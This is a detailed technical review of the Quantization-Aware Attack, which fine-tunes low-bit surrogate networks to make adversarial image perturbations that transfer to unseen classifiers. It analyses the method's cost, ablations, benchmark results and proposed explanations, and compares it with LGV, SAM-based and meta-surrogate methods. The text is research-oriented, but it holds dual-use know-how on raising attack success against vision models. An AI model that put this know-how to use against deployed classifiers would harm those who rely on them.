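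Even with alternation, the attacker doesn't know where the rounding boundaries are. After the second step the activations are 0.78 and 0.18, which still round to 1 and 0.25, so the rounded network's output hasn't changed. Two unrounded steps would have lowered both pixels and brought a₁ to 0.76, just above the boundary at 0.75, so alternation delays the crossing in this example. Yang and colleagues report that it usually helps on real networks.

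### A version without fine-tuning

QAA can also skip the training stage by using a surrogate produced by PTQ. Yang and colleagues used a VGG-16 that the PTQ method QDrop had reduced to 2 bits. In this version the weights and activations switch precision together, so the attack alternates between a fully quantized network and the original 32-bit one.

PTQ keeps the trained weights, so turning off the rounding restores the original classifier and the batch-normalization statistics from its training. Weights and running averages stay fixed during the attack, so the two precisions can't corrupt each other's statistics.

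Neither version of QAA therefore fully matches the stated objective. The QAT version minimizes a sum of two losses but never uses 32-bit weights, while the PTQ version uses them but doesn't minimize anything over the surrogate's weights. The PTQ surrogate is in effect an ensemble of a network and its rounded copy, and each gradient comes from only one of them. QDrop may have partly prepared this surrogate for switching, since it randomly skips activation rounding during calibration.

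The PTQ version also widens the choice of surrogates, because an attacker can apply PTQ to almost any public full-precision classifier. Most QAT researchers release only ResNets, and Yang and colleagues say this is why they tested so few architectures.

### Cost compared with other designs

Training a network for deployment at several precisions takes much longer than QAA's fine-tuning. The table compares the ImageNet experiments. It includes the method from *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which updates the weights after each precision instead of adding the losses first. The last column multiplies the number of passes through the data by the number of settings tried on each batch.

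| Method | Settings trained together | Weight updates | Forward passes per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 bits | One per batch, from five losses | 400 |
| Guerra and colleagues | 2- or 32-bit weights with 2- or 32-bit activations | One per batch, from four losses | 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits | Four per batch, one after each loss | 360 |
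| Yang and colleagues | 2-bit weights with 2-bit or unrounded activations | One per batch, from one loss | 1 |

The comparison favors QAA because it leaves out the training that produced the 2-bit starting point. The goals also differ, since the other three methods need a network that classifies accurately at every setting, and they nearly achieve this. Guerra and colleagues' shared ResNet-18 was 62.4% accurate on ImageNet with 2-bit weights and activations, compared with 62.6% for a separately trained network. An attacker needs only gradients that mislead other networks, and can accept some loss of accuracy at either precision.

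One set of weights may not be able to serve very different precisions. Yu and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.9 to 1 between the weight gradients of different bit-widths during joint training, so the losses push the weights in nearly the same direction. Huang and colleagues still observed severe competition, especially between 2 bits and the higher precisions. They trace it to the gradients of the quantizer's scale factors, which differ greatly in size between bit-widths. Giving each precision its own learning rate for these factors raised the 2-bit accuracy of a shared ResNet-50 from 70.28% to 72.31%. QAA should largely avoid this competition because it uses only one weight precision and updates its activation scale only in the rounded state.

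Sharing weights across precisions saves more storage than training time. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 takes 104 megabytes for all five precisions, compared with 220 for five separate models. Huang and colleagues report saving about a seventh of the training time for a ResNet-18 at four precisions, which took 16.3 hours on four GPUs instead of 19.0 hours for separate training. QAA can save more storage because its weights never switch precision, so the attacker can discard the full-precision master copy after fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' format, a 2-bit ResNet-34 takes 5.70 megabytes, compared with 83.2 in full precision.

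An attacker could instead use an ensemble of a 32-bit and a 2-bit network. Yang and colleagues object that ensembles multiply the computation because the attacker has to train and run several models. Two of the three ensembles they test combine the outputs of both networks, so ten iterations take twenty forward and backward passes, compared with ten for QAA. The third picks one network at random for each iteration and needs only ten passes. If both networks are available for download, an ensemble also avoids QAA's epoch of fine-tuning. Storing both models takes under 90 megabytes, which is negligible for anyone able to run the attack.

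QAA's efficiency advantage is clearer against LGV, an attack that fine-tunes a full-precision network for ten epochs, saves 40 copies during training and uses a different copy at each iteration. According to Yang and colleagues, QAA achieves similar success rates with a tenth of the training and a fortieth of the storage. The storage figure is based only on the number of networks. If its 2-bit weights were packed, QAA's single ResNet-34 would take less than a five-hundredth of the space of LGV's 40 full-precision copies.

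## How much attack success rises, and which step raises it

In Yang and colleagues' main test, QAA raised MIM's success rate against standard full-precision classifiers from 58.2% to 79.1%. The 58.2% comes from an ordinary 32-bit ResNet-34 surrogate, so the increase combines the effects of three changes: using a 2-bit network, fine-tuning it for an epoch, and switching between activation states during the attack. Switching contributes the most. On both standard and quantized targets, the gain is smaller for attacks that already transfer well.

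### Average gains on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests use 1,000 validation images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. Of the 21 target models, seven are standard full-precision classifiers (three Inception-type networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and five are Inception-type networks with adversarial training. The other nine are quantized with PTQ: ResNet-50 and VGG-16 at 8, 4 and 2 bits, and MobileNet-V2 at 8, 4 and 3 bits. The CIFAR-10 tests use 16 targets and a budget of 8/255. All results here are for ImageNet.

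Yang and colleagues tested QAA with MIM and several other attacks. CIM is MIM with random resizing, shifting and rescaling of the image. FIA and RPA disrupt the middle-layer features that matter most to the surrogate's output. The table gives average success rates in percent, first with a 32-bit ResNet-34 surrogate, then with the QAA version.

| Attack | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets | Quantized targets |
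|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 58.2 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 34.6 | 81.9 → 93.7 |
| CIM | 88.9 → 93.5 | 73.8 → 82.6 | 94.1 → 97.7 |
| FIA | 83.6 → 90.3 | 51.5 → 64.7 | 94.8 → 98.0 |
| RPA | 83.8 → 90.5 | 52.8 → 66.3 | 95.0 → 97.6 |

QAA raises every average success rate. The gains are large compared with the variation between repeated runs, whose standard deviation never exceeded 1.1 points. They are sometimes also large compared with the difference between attacks. On standard targets, MIM with QAA comes within 5 points of FIA without it. But switching from MIM to CIM raises success more than adding QAA to MIM does. CIM on an ordinary surrogate beats MIM on a QAA surrogate in all three groups, by 39 points on the adversarially trained targets.

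The table gives a success rate of 34.6% for MIM with QAA on adversarially trained targets, using the ResNet-34 surrogate, but the individual results in the 2023 version of the paper average 46.1%. Those results are probably a mistake, because they conflict with the same version's text, which gives an average gain of 7.5 points across the ResNet-34 and VGG-16 surrogates. The VGG-16 surrogate gained 3.7 points, which implies a gain of 11.3 points for ResNet-34 and a success rate of 34.6%.

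### The same target at different precisions

Yang and colleagues designed QAA for targets of unknown bit-width, so it should help most when the target's precision differs from the ordinary surrogate's. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 appear among both the standard and the quantized targets, which allows a rough check. The table shows the results for MIM with ResNet-34 surrogates, and its last column gives the share of the 32-bit surrogate's failures that QAA eliminates.

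| Target | 32-bit surrogate | QAA surrogate | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 76.2 | 91.0 | 14.8 | 62% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 76.6 | 91.1 | 14.5 | 62% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit | 77.1 | 92.9 | 15.8 | 69% |
| ResNet-50, 2-bit | 87.6 | 97.0 | 9.4 | 76% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 76.3 | 90.6 | 14.3 | 60% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 76.0 | 89.7 | 13.7 | 57% |
| VGG-16, 4-bit | 78.0 | 91.8 | 13.8 | 63% |
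| VGG-16, 2-bit | 86.9 | 95.0 | 8.1 | 62% |

The gain is almost the same against unquantized 32-bit targets as against 8-bit and 4-bit ones, so QAA seems to improve transfer in general, not mainly transfer across a gap in precision. The ResNet-50 figures are consistent with an extra benefit at very low precision, but the VGG-16 figures don't show one.

The gains at 2 bits are smaller in percentage points partly because of how Yang and colleagues count successes. They count any answer that differs from the correct label, and they don't mention removing images the target already got wrong without an attack. PTQ networks misclassify many more unattacked images at 2 or 3 bits than at 8, which would raise the success rate of any attack on them. This may be why even the 32-bit surrogate appears to do better on the 2-bit targets than on the full-precision ones.

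The share of failures eliminated avoids the problem. The target's ordinary errors reduce both surrogates' failure rates by the same factor, which cancels when one rate is divided by the other, assuming the attack doesn't accidentally correct any of those errors.

Errors that the target already makes on clean images could inflate the highest success rates considerably. With QAA, MIM's success rate on the 3-bit MobileNet-V2 rises from 94.0% to 97.0%. If that target misclassified a hypothetical 40% of the clean images, the attack would have fooled it on 90% of the others without QAA and 95% with it. QAA would still halve the failures, but 97% would overstate how often the attack changes a correct answer.

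All nine quantized targets were made with PTQ, so the tests provide little evidence about networks made with QAT, the usual method at 2 to 4 bits. The 8-bit targets are close copies of the original networks, so their results add little to the full-precision ones.

### Splitting the gain into steps

Yang and colleagues also ran MIM with the QAA surrogate held in one activation state for all ten iterations. Comparing these runs with those on the ordinary surrogates shows roughly how much each step adds. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the seven standard targets. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 labels appear to have been swapped, so they are corrected here.

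| Surrogate during the attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit network | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary 2-bit network | 65.4 | 59.7 |
| Fine-tuned, activations always unrounded | 66.4 | 59.3 |
| Fine-tuned, activations always 2-bit | 71.0 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned, activations alternating | 79.1 | 71.7 |

For ResNet-34, replacing the 32-bit network with a 2-bit one adds 7.2 points to attack success. Fine-tuning adds 5.6 if the activations stay at 2 bits during the attack, and alternation adds another 8.1. For ResNet-18, the same steps add 2.9, 3.5 and 8.5 points. Alternation accounts for about two fifths of the total gain for ResNet-34 and more than half for ResNet-18. It is also the most consistent step, beating the better fixed state by at least 5 points on all seven targets with both surrogates.

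Anyone can take the first step by downloading a 2-bit network, so the fairest measure of QAA itself is its improvement over that network. That improvement is 13.7 points for ResNet-34 and 12.0 for ResNet-18, rather than 20.9 and 14.9.

Fine-tuning alone has a less consistent effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that each state of the QAA surrogate improves on an ordinary network of the same bit-width, but with unrounded activations, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 does slightly worse than the ordinary 32-bit one against ResNet-50 (72.1% versus 74.4%) and ResNet-152 (54.3% versus 56.7%). The comparison is also inexact because the surrogate's "32-bit" state still has 2-bit weights.

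How the gain divides between the steps depends on the order in which they are added. The results don't include an ordinary 2-bit network that alternates its activations without fine-tuning, so they can't distinguish two possibilities. Such a network might lose accuracy when its activations are suddenly unrounded, in which case alternation would work only because fine-tuning had prepared the network for it. Or it might transfer almost as well as QAA, in which case the epoch of training would be largely unnecessary.

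The version of QAA built with PTQ gives some evidence that alternating precision can help without fine-tuning. Its surrogate is a pre-trained 2-bit VGG-16 that switches precision during the attack. MIM's average success rate on the standard targets rises from 55.5% with an ordinary 32-bit VGG-16 to 60.6% with this surrogate, though part of the gain may come from using a 2-bit network rather than from alternation. The gain is much smaller than with ResNet-34, but the architecture and quantization method also differ, so the difference can't be attributed to the missing epoch of fine-tuning.

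### Other ways to use two precisions

To test whether extra training alone explained the gain, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34 in four other ways with the same settings. They gave a low-bit network more training at its own precision, fine-tuned a 2-bit network with a 32-bit objective, applied the two-precision objective to a 32-bit network, and trained a quantized network with unrounded activations only. None of these matched QAA. They take this as evidence that the gain comes from the training objective and not from fine-tuning itself.

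That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because the paper does not report whether the four alternative surrogates also switched activation states during the attack. If they stayed in one state, switching gave QAA an advantage of about 8 points that did not come from its training. A fair comparison would use the same alternating attack with every surrogate or keep them all in one state.

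Yang and colleagues also compared QAA, which uses a single fine-tuned network, with their three ensembles of two ordinary networks, a 32-bit and a 2-bit ResNet-34. QAA did better than all three on every target except ResNet-50, where the ensemble that combines the networks' class scores did slightly better. They point out that the surrogates were also ResNets, so ResNet-50 was the target most similar to them.

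The ensemble that picks one network at random for each iteration comes closest to QAA in attack success. QAA's lead over it suggests that two states of one fine-tuned network are a better pair than two separate networks. The fine-tuning again complicates the comparison, because the ensemble's two networks did not receive an extra epoch of training.

QAA also beat ordinary 5-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit surrogates on every target in this comparison. It is still unknown whether 2-bit weights with 2-bit and unrounded activations are the best combination. Yang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to search through the alternatives.

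### Small gains and one suspicious gain

CIM already succeeds on 94.1% of images against the quantized targets with an ordinary ResNet-34 surrogate. QAA adds only 3.6 points, partly because there is little room left to improve. The failure rate still falls from 5.9% to 2.3%, a proportional reduction similar to MIM's. The gain may matter little to an attacker who needs only one image to work, but it matters more when many images must work in succession.

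QAA adds little to SSA, an attack that randomly alters the image's frequency components before computing each gradient. SSA's average success rate on the quantized targets rises only from 86.5% to 90.0%, and a ceiling can't explain the small gain because SSA had more room to improve than CIM. Against the 8-bit ResNet-50, SSA's rate falls from 86.7% to 85.9%, a difference of eight images that could be chance, while MIM gains 14.5 points on the same target. SSA is ahead of MIM without QAA but falls behind it when both use QAA. The benefits of QAA and SSA's frequency changes evidently overlap, or the two methods interfere with each other.

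Gains are also smaller with the VGG-16 surrogate. The reported average success rate for MIM on quantized targets rises from 80.5% to 86.4%. But three of the nine targets are versions of VGG-16, on which attacks from the ordinary surrogate already succeed at least 99.8% of the time. On the other six, MIM rises from 70.9% to 79.6% and CIM from 90.2% to 93.7%. SSA gains less than 2 points on those six and again does slightly worse against the 8-bit ResNet-50.

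The largest improvement in the paper is 31.1 points, for Admix with a ResNet-34 surrogate on the quantized targets. Admix mixes a faint image from another class into the input before computing the gradient. Its average success rate rises from 63.9% to 95.0%, which is unremarkable because it lies between the rates for MIM and CIM with QAA. The starting rate of 63.9% is odd because it is 18 points below that of MIM, a simpler attack that Admix builds on.

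Admix is stronger than MIM on full-precision targets in Yang and colleagues' own results. In an independent benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Admix with a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled VGG-16 on 79.9% of images, compared with 57.9% for MIM. Rounding the targets to 8 bits should not reverse this order, because the success rates of MIM, FIA and RPA each differ by no more than half a point between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Yet Admix reaches only 55.7% on the 8-bit ResNet-50, compared with 76.6% for MIM.

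The results with the VGG-16 surrogate are more plausible. On the six quantized targets of other architectures, ordinary Admix averages 73.6%, slightly better than MIM, and QAA raises it by only 2 points. The 31.1-point figure therefore probably reflects a faulty or badly configured baseline for ResNet-34, and it should not be used as an upper estimate of what QAA can do.

### The comparison with LGV

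Yang and colleagues also compared QAA with LGV, which draws on 40 saved copies of a full-precision surrogate, and with a combination of the two. Each iteration of the combined method used either one of these copies or the QAA surrogate. All versions used CIM, which averages 88.9% success on standard targets and 73.8% on adversarially trained ones without QAA or LGV. The table gives success rates in percent.

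| Targets | QAA | LGV | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Inception-type networks | 91.0 | 89.8 | 92.9 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| All seven standard targets | 93.5 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Five adversarially trained targets | 82.6 | 82.4 | 87.1 |

QAA's attack success rate is half a point lower than LGV's on the standard targets and the same on the adversarially trained ones, and QAA uses a tenth of the fine-tuning. It does better than LGV on Inception-type networks and worse on ResNets and VGGs. This fits the ensemble results, where the only target on which QAA did worse was also a ResNet.

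The comparison may understate LGV. If LGV also ran for only ten iterations, the attack on each image used just ten of the 40 saved networks, and the other 30 had no effect on that image. An attacker could then save fewer copies with little loss of attack success, which would narrow QAA's storage advantage.

Combining QAA and LGV adds 4.5 points to the better of the two on the adversarially trained targets, which suggests that they don't improve transfer in exactly the same way. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because Yang and colleagues tried several ratios of the two kinds of surrogate before settling on equal use. They also list the combined training time as ten times QAA's, the same as for LGV alone, but it should be eleven times because the attacker also needs QAA's epoch.

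### Tests by other researchers

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the first independent test of QAA on a wide range of targets. It tests more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, ten iterations and MIM as the usual update rule. One reason for the benchmark is that new attacks often look better than they are. Several failed to beat older methods when all ran under the same settings.

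The targets include four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Most of this research uses convolutional networks, which instead apply small filters across the image. The targets also include five defences, some of which clean the image before classifying it. The table gives average success rates in percent and leaves out ResNet-50, which was the surrogate for MIM. DRA, an older method from 2022, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images.

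| Targets | MIM | QAA | LGV | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MobileNet-V2, Inception v3 | 49.6 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Four vision transformers | 22.8 | 32.1 | 44.6 | 82.0 |
| Five defences | 31.5 | 30.4 | 44.1 | 82.3 |

Attacks from the QAA surrogate succeed much less often on transformers than on convolutional networks. They fool the original vision transformer, ViT, on 18.1% of images, compared with 14.5% for MIM, and do better on Visformer (42.6%) and Swin (39.8%). An attack from a convolutional surrogate can succeed on transformers, since DRA reaches 82.0% on the same four targets.

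Against the defences, QAA's average success rate is slightly below MIM's because of one target, NRP, which tries to remove the perturbation from the image. Against NRP, QAA succeeds 27.7% of the time and MIM 58.5%. Without NRP, QAA's average would be 6 points higher than MIM's.

These columns are not a controlled comparison, because the attacks did not all use the same surrogate. MIM and DRA used ResNet-50, while QAA used its own trained model. LGV is listed with attacks that generate their examples on several networks at once. Those networks include the three convolutional targets in the first row, so LGV's 91.2% may not measure transfer to unseen networks. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks from different categories, and they group LGV with the ensemble attacks and QAA with the methods that modify a single model.

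The 34-point lead over MIM in the first row is therefore not an estimate of QAA's benefit. Attacks from MIM's ResNet-50 surrogate fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary ResNet-34 in the original tests. A weaker starting surrogate would make QAA look better. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained with more varied images and which they note are more robust. If they used these weights, that could account for part of the difference.

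QAA's absolute success rates are easier to compare with the original ones. For MIM with ResNet-34, the benchmark reports 90.7% on VGG-16 and Yang and colleagues report 90.6%. On Inception v3 the figures are 72.9% and 75.2%, which is also close for separate tests. The results differ more on ResNet-50, with 76.3% in the benchmark and 91.0% in the original, and newer weights in the target could again be the reason.

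The benchmark may not have run QAA as published. Wang and colleagues describe QAA as using random rounding and an additional loss that aligns gradients during the attack, but the published algorithm has neither. The close match on VGG-16 and Inception v3 suggests, but doesn't prove, that only the description is wrong.

The benchmark has no quantized targets, so it doesn't test QAA's original purpose. Guesmi and colleagues later attacked quantized targets and cited QAA, but they generated all their adversarial patches on ordinary 32-bit surrogates. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated QAA's tests on quantized networks or built a QAA surrogate from a vision transformer.

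## Why the fine-tuned surrogate transfers better

Yang and colleagues offer three explanations for QAA's success: its perturbations survive rounding better, its gradients are closer to the targets' gradients, and its loss surface is flatter. They measured all three but concede that they have no more rigorous account. Other research gives the most support to the flatness explanation, but on ResNet-34 the flatness comes from 2-bit quantization, not from the fine-tuning that follows.

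### Perturbations inside the target

To look for quantization shift, Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of each layer of the target for a clean image x and its attacked version x′. If fₖ is the output of layer k, the divergence is

‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x)‖.

A divergence of 0 means that the attack didn't change the layer's output. Lin and colleagues had used the same measure on one layer of a Wide ResNet. Yang and colleagues used ResNet-34s for both the surrogates and the targets, with the targets quantized to 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits. Examples from the full-precision surrogate produced much lower divergence than examples made directly on the target. The drop was smaller for QAA's examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that quantization shift weakens the ordinary attack and that QAA resists it.

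However, low divergence can have other causes. Suppose a layer has two activations, both 0.40 for the clean image, and the target rounds them to 2 bits.

| Activations after the attack | Divergence before rounding | Divergence after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.42, 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.52, 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The attack in the top row had a substantial effect, but rounding erased it. The attack in the middle row hardly affected the layer, perhaps because it followed a misleading gradient. Both end with a divergence of 0. Comparing the values just before and just after rounding would distinguish the two cases, as would testing a full-precision target trained separately from the surrogate, but the experiment includes neither.

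QAA's surrogate could also transfer better here because it started from the target's own weights. It was fine-tuned for only one epoch from a released 2-bit ResNet-34, which may be the same network as the 2-bit target.

The success rates are stronger evidence against this explanation. QAA helped about as much against full-precision versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as against their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. A full-precision target doesn't round away perturbations, so the gain there must have another cause.

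### A small rise in gradient similarity

Yang and colleagues measured gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between each surrogate's loss gradients and those of 16 targets. The average was 0.1180 for the 32-bit ResNet-34, 0.1186 for the 4-bit version, 0.1196 for the 2-bit version and 0.1250 for QAA. It isn't clear which 16 targets they used, because their ImageNet tests have 21 and only their CIFAR-10 tests have 16.

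The cosine's rise from 0.1180 to 0.1250 is about 6%. For a small step, the target's loss increases in proportion to the cosine, so this rise has roughly the same effect as a 6% larger perturbation. In *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), the momentum attack with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate fooled ten ImageNet targets on an average of 12.3% of images at a budget of 2/255, 26.8% at 4/255 and 46.3% at 8/255. Doubling the budget therefore added 15 to 20 points. This suggests that a 6% increase would add only 1 or 2 points, whereas QAA raised MIM's success by about 21.

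This conversion uses different targets and smaller budgets, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much. A more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured similarity only at the clean image. An attack takes ten steps, and two surrogates whose gradients are almost equally well aligned at the first step could differ more at later ones. Measuring similarity at every step would show whether QAA's advantage grows.

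The result also depends on whether the QAA surrogate's activations were rounded during the measurement, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose its two states produce gradients of equal length, each with cosine c to the target's gradient and cosine ρ to each other. The average of the two gradients then has cosine

c · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

to the target's gradient. With c = 0.1196 and ρ = 0.83, this is 0.125. Averaging two states could therefore account for QAA's whole advantage over the ordinary 2-bit network, even if neither state were better aligned than that network. An alternating MIM attack benefits from this kind of averaging anyway.

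A fixed network has the same gradient every time at a given image, so repeating the calculation reveals only arithmetic noise. Yang and colleagues call the advantage statistically significant because the largest standard deviation was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is even smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.12 (about 7 × 10⁻⁹). This deviation doesn't measure how much the similarity would change if someone trained the surrogate again, so it doesn't support their claim.

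Differences between training runs can be large. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained each kind of surrogate from three random seeds. PGD examples from their ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates fooled a VGG16 on 71.4% of images, with an error bar of ±3.5 points. This variation is in attack success rather than similarity, but it is a reason to doubt a difference of 0.0054 between two individual networks.

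The QAA surrogate is on average less than 1% closer to the targets than the 32-bit surrogate is, although a three-dimensional map in the QAA paper places it at the centre of the targets and seems to offer stronger evidence. The average distances on the map are 0.8750 for QAA and 0.8820 for the 32-bit surrogate, where distance is 1 minus the similarity between two networks.

### Sharpness in weights and pixels

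A loss surface is flat around a point if small changes in any direction barely affect the loss. Yang and colleagues measured the opposite property, sharpness, in two spaces. For a surrogate with weights w, weight-space sharpness is

100 × [max L(w + η) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)],

where η may change each weight by at most r. If the loss is 1 and the worst such change raises it to 1.5, the sharpness is 25. Input-space sharpness concerns the pixels of a finished adversarial example x′, where the loss is already high, and measures how far a small change can lower it:

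100 × [L(x′) − min L(x′ + η)] / [1 + min L(x′ + η)].

They searched for the worst change with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Surrogate | Weights, r = 0.0005 | Weights, r = 0.001 | Pixels, r = 0.0005 | Pixels, r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 60.8 | 125.8 | 71.8 | 146.1 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 24.3 | 52.2 | 25.6 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-34, QAA | 25.4 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 58.7 |
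| VGG-16, 32-bit | 76.9 | 172.2 | 91.3 | 195.2 |
| VGG-16, 2-bit | 38.7 | 86.0 | 42.7 | 101.1 |
| VGG-16, QAA | 30.8 | 69.6 | 25.6 | 58.4 |

On ResNet-34, plain 2-bit quantization removes about 60% of the sharpness. QAA is slightly sharper than the 2-bit network at the smaller radius and slightly flatter at the larger one, yet its success rate is almost 14 points higher. Flatness could explain why a 2-bit surrogate beats a 32-bit one, but it doesn't explain what fine-tuning and alternation add. Gradient similarity rises only slightly, but unlike the drop in sharpness, about three quarters of that rise comes after the switch to 2 bits.

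VGG-16 doesn't fit the flatness explanation well either. QAA makes its loss considerably flatter than 2-bit quantization does, but MIM gains only 5 points over the 32-bit surrogate. This version of QAA switches between the original VGG-16, with a weight sharpness of 76.9, and its 2-bit copy, with 38.7, yet the pair's sharpness is 30.8, lower than either. A weight change that raises the loss in one state may do little in the other, which would make their average loss flatter. The search may also have missed the worst change because it switched states as it went.

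Sharpness is hard to measure in a rounded network. If the search changes the full-precision master weights, rounding will erase most changes as small as 0.0005, and the network will look flat regardless of its loss surface. The search also relies on the STE to pass gradients through rounding, and if those gradients are misleading, it will underestimate sharpness. The pixel radii are tiny compared with the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level on the 0–255 scale, while the attack may move a pixel by 16 levels.

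### Why a flat surrogate should help

The flatness explanation comes from *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), whose method attacks many saved copies of one surrogate. The explanation assumes that the target's loss surface has a similar shape to the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An attack climbs to a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the target's peak is a distance d away and has curvature h, the target's loss at the attacked image is about ½hd² below its maximum. For d = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5 on a peak with curvature 4 and 0.125 on one with curvature 1. Attacks can therefore transfer despite a larger mismatch between the two models when the peak is broad.

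The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights fell from 558 in the original network to 168 in a typical saved copy, and to 30 in a network made by averaging the weights of all the copies. Adversarial examples from the averaged network fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 on 84.9% of images, compared with 45.3% for those from the original network.

The individual copies, however, transferred worse than the original network even though they were flatter. Using a different copy at each attack step worked best, with 95.4% success on the same ResNet-50. The QAA results are similar, with alternation adding more than fine-tuning. In both methods, changing the network between steps may stop the image from overfitting to any one version of the network. This seems to explain the gain from alternation better than any of the three measurements by Yang and colleagues.

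Theory only partly explains these experimental results. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reported better transfer from attacks that seek flat regions, but acknowledged that no theory connected flatness to transferability. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) found that, on an Inception v3 surrogate, sets of adversarial examples transferred better when the loss varied less around them, with a perfect rank correlation.

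*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derived an upper bound on an attack's expected failure on unknown targets. Its terms include the attack's failure on the surrogates, the sharpness around the adversarial example, and the discrepancy between surrogate and target models. A flat surrogate can therefore transfer badly if it differs too much from the target. Under this bound, fine-tuning could also help by reducing that discrepancy, even without making the surrogate flatter.

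### Better surrogates without quantization

Training a network for flatness tests the effect of flatness more directly than measuring it afterwards. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM with an unusually large move raised a full-precision ResNet-50's average success on ten ImageNet targets from 17.8% to 48.8% at a budget of 4/255, but doubled the training computation. Stronger weight decay, another form of regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced transfer.

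Slightly robust networks also make good surrogates. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s trained on adversarial images with very small perturbations, of Euclidean length at most 0.1. With their best loss function, the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 40.0% to 78.8% against VGG16 and from 3.9% to 33.4% against the transformer ViT. When the perturbation limit in training was 1, success against VGG16 dropped to 62.4%. They argue that slightly robust networks use features shared by all the ordinary networks they tested, while very robust ones do not use fragile features that ordinary networks rely on.

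Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother with respect to the pixels, which helps transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the targets'. Small training perturbations provide most of the smoothness and reduce the similarity only a little. In Yang and colleagues' figures, 2-bit quantization makes the surrogate both flatter and slightly better aligned with the targets, so it avoids the trade-off.

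Zhang and colleagues' best surrogates combined SAM with a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the input pixels. They raised the attack success rate against VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 71.4% to 96.6% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Strong CutMix augmentation, which pastes parts of one training image into another, lowered the rate to 15.7%.

Other methods train the surrogate directly for transfer. In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), Qin, Xiong and colleagues craft examples on a "meta-surrogate", test them on ordinary source networks, and update the meta-surrogate's weights to increase those networks' losses. This requires differentiating through the attack, including the sign function, whose derivative, like that of rounding, is zero almost everywhere. They therefore train with a smooth approximation of PGD and switch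 to ordinary PGD for the final attack.

With Inception v3 as the only source network, the meta-surrogate's examples fooled Inception v4 on 90.9% of images, compared with 79.6% for the best existing method in the comparison. The result depends on the choice of architecture. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, the default meta-surrogate fooled Inception v3 on 44.7% of images, less than the 53.2% for a plain momentum attack. QAA's fine-tuning is less direct than meta-surrogate training because it includes no test of whether an attack transfers.

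Adversarial weight tuning needs no training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), adjust the surrogate while attacking each image. In each iteration, they first update the weights with a step similar to SAM's, lowering the loss on both the clean image and the current adversarial one, and then change the pixels to raise the loss. They restore the original weights after finishing each image.

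The method relies on a link between flatness with respect to the pixels and flatness with respect to the weights. Across images, the sizes of the two gradients had a correlation of 0.93, so reducing one should reduce the other. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack success rate against ViT-B/16 rose from 49.2% for the best earlier method to 59.0%. The average improvement was nearly 5% on convolutional networks and 10% on transformers.

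These experiments use different targets, budgets and baselines, so we can't rank the methods by their gains. But they show that an attacker can get improvements as large as QAA's without reducing precision.

### Rounding or ordinary noise

There is a theoretical reason to think that quantization works like any other noise. AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, treat rounding as a small random error Δ added to the weights. If ŷ is the network's output, a first-order approximation gives

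ŷ(w + Δ) ≈ ŷ(w) + Δᵀ∇ŷ(w).

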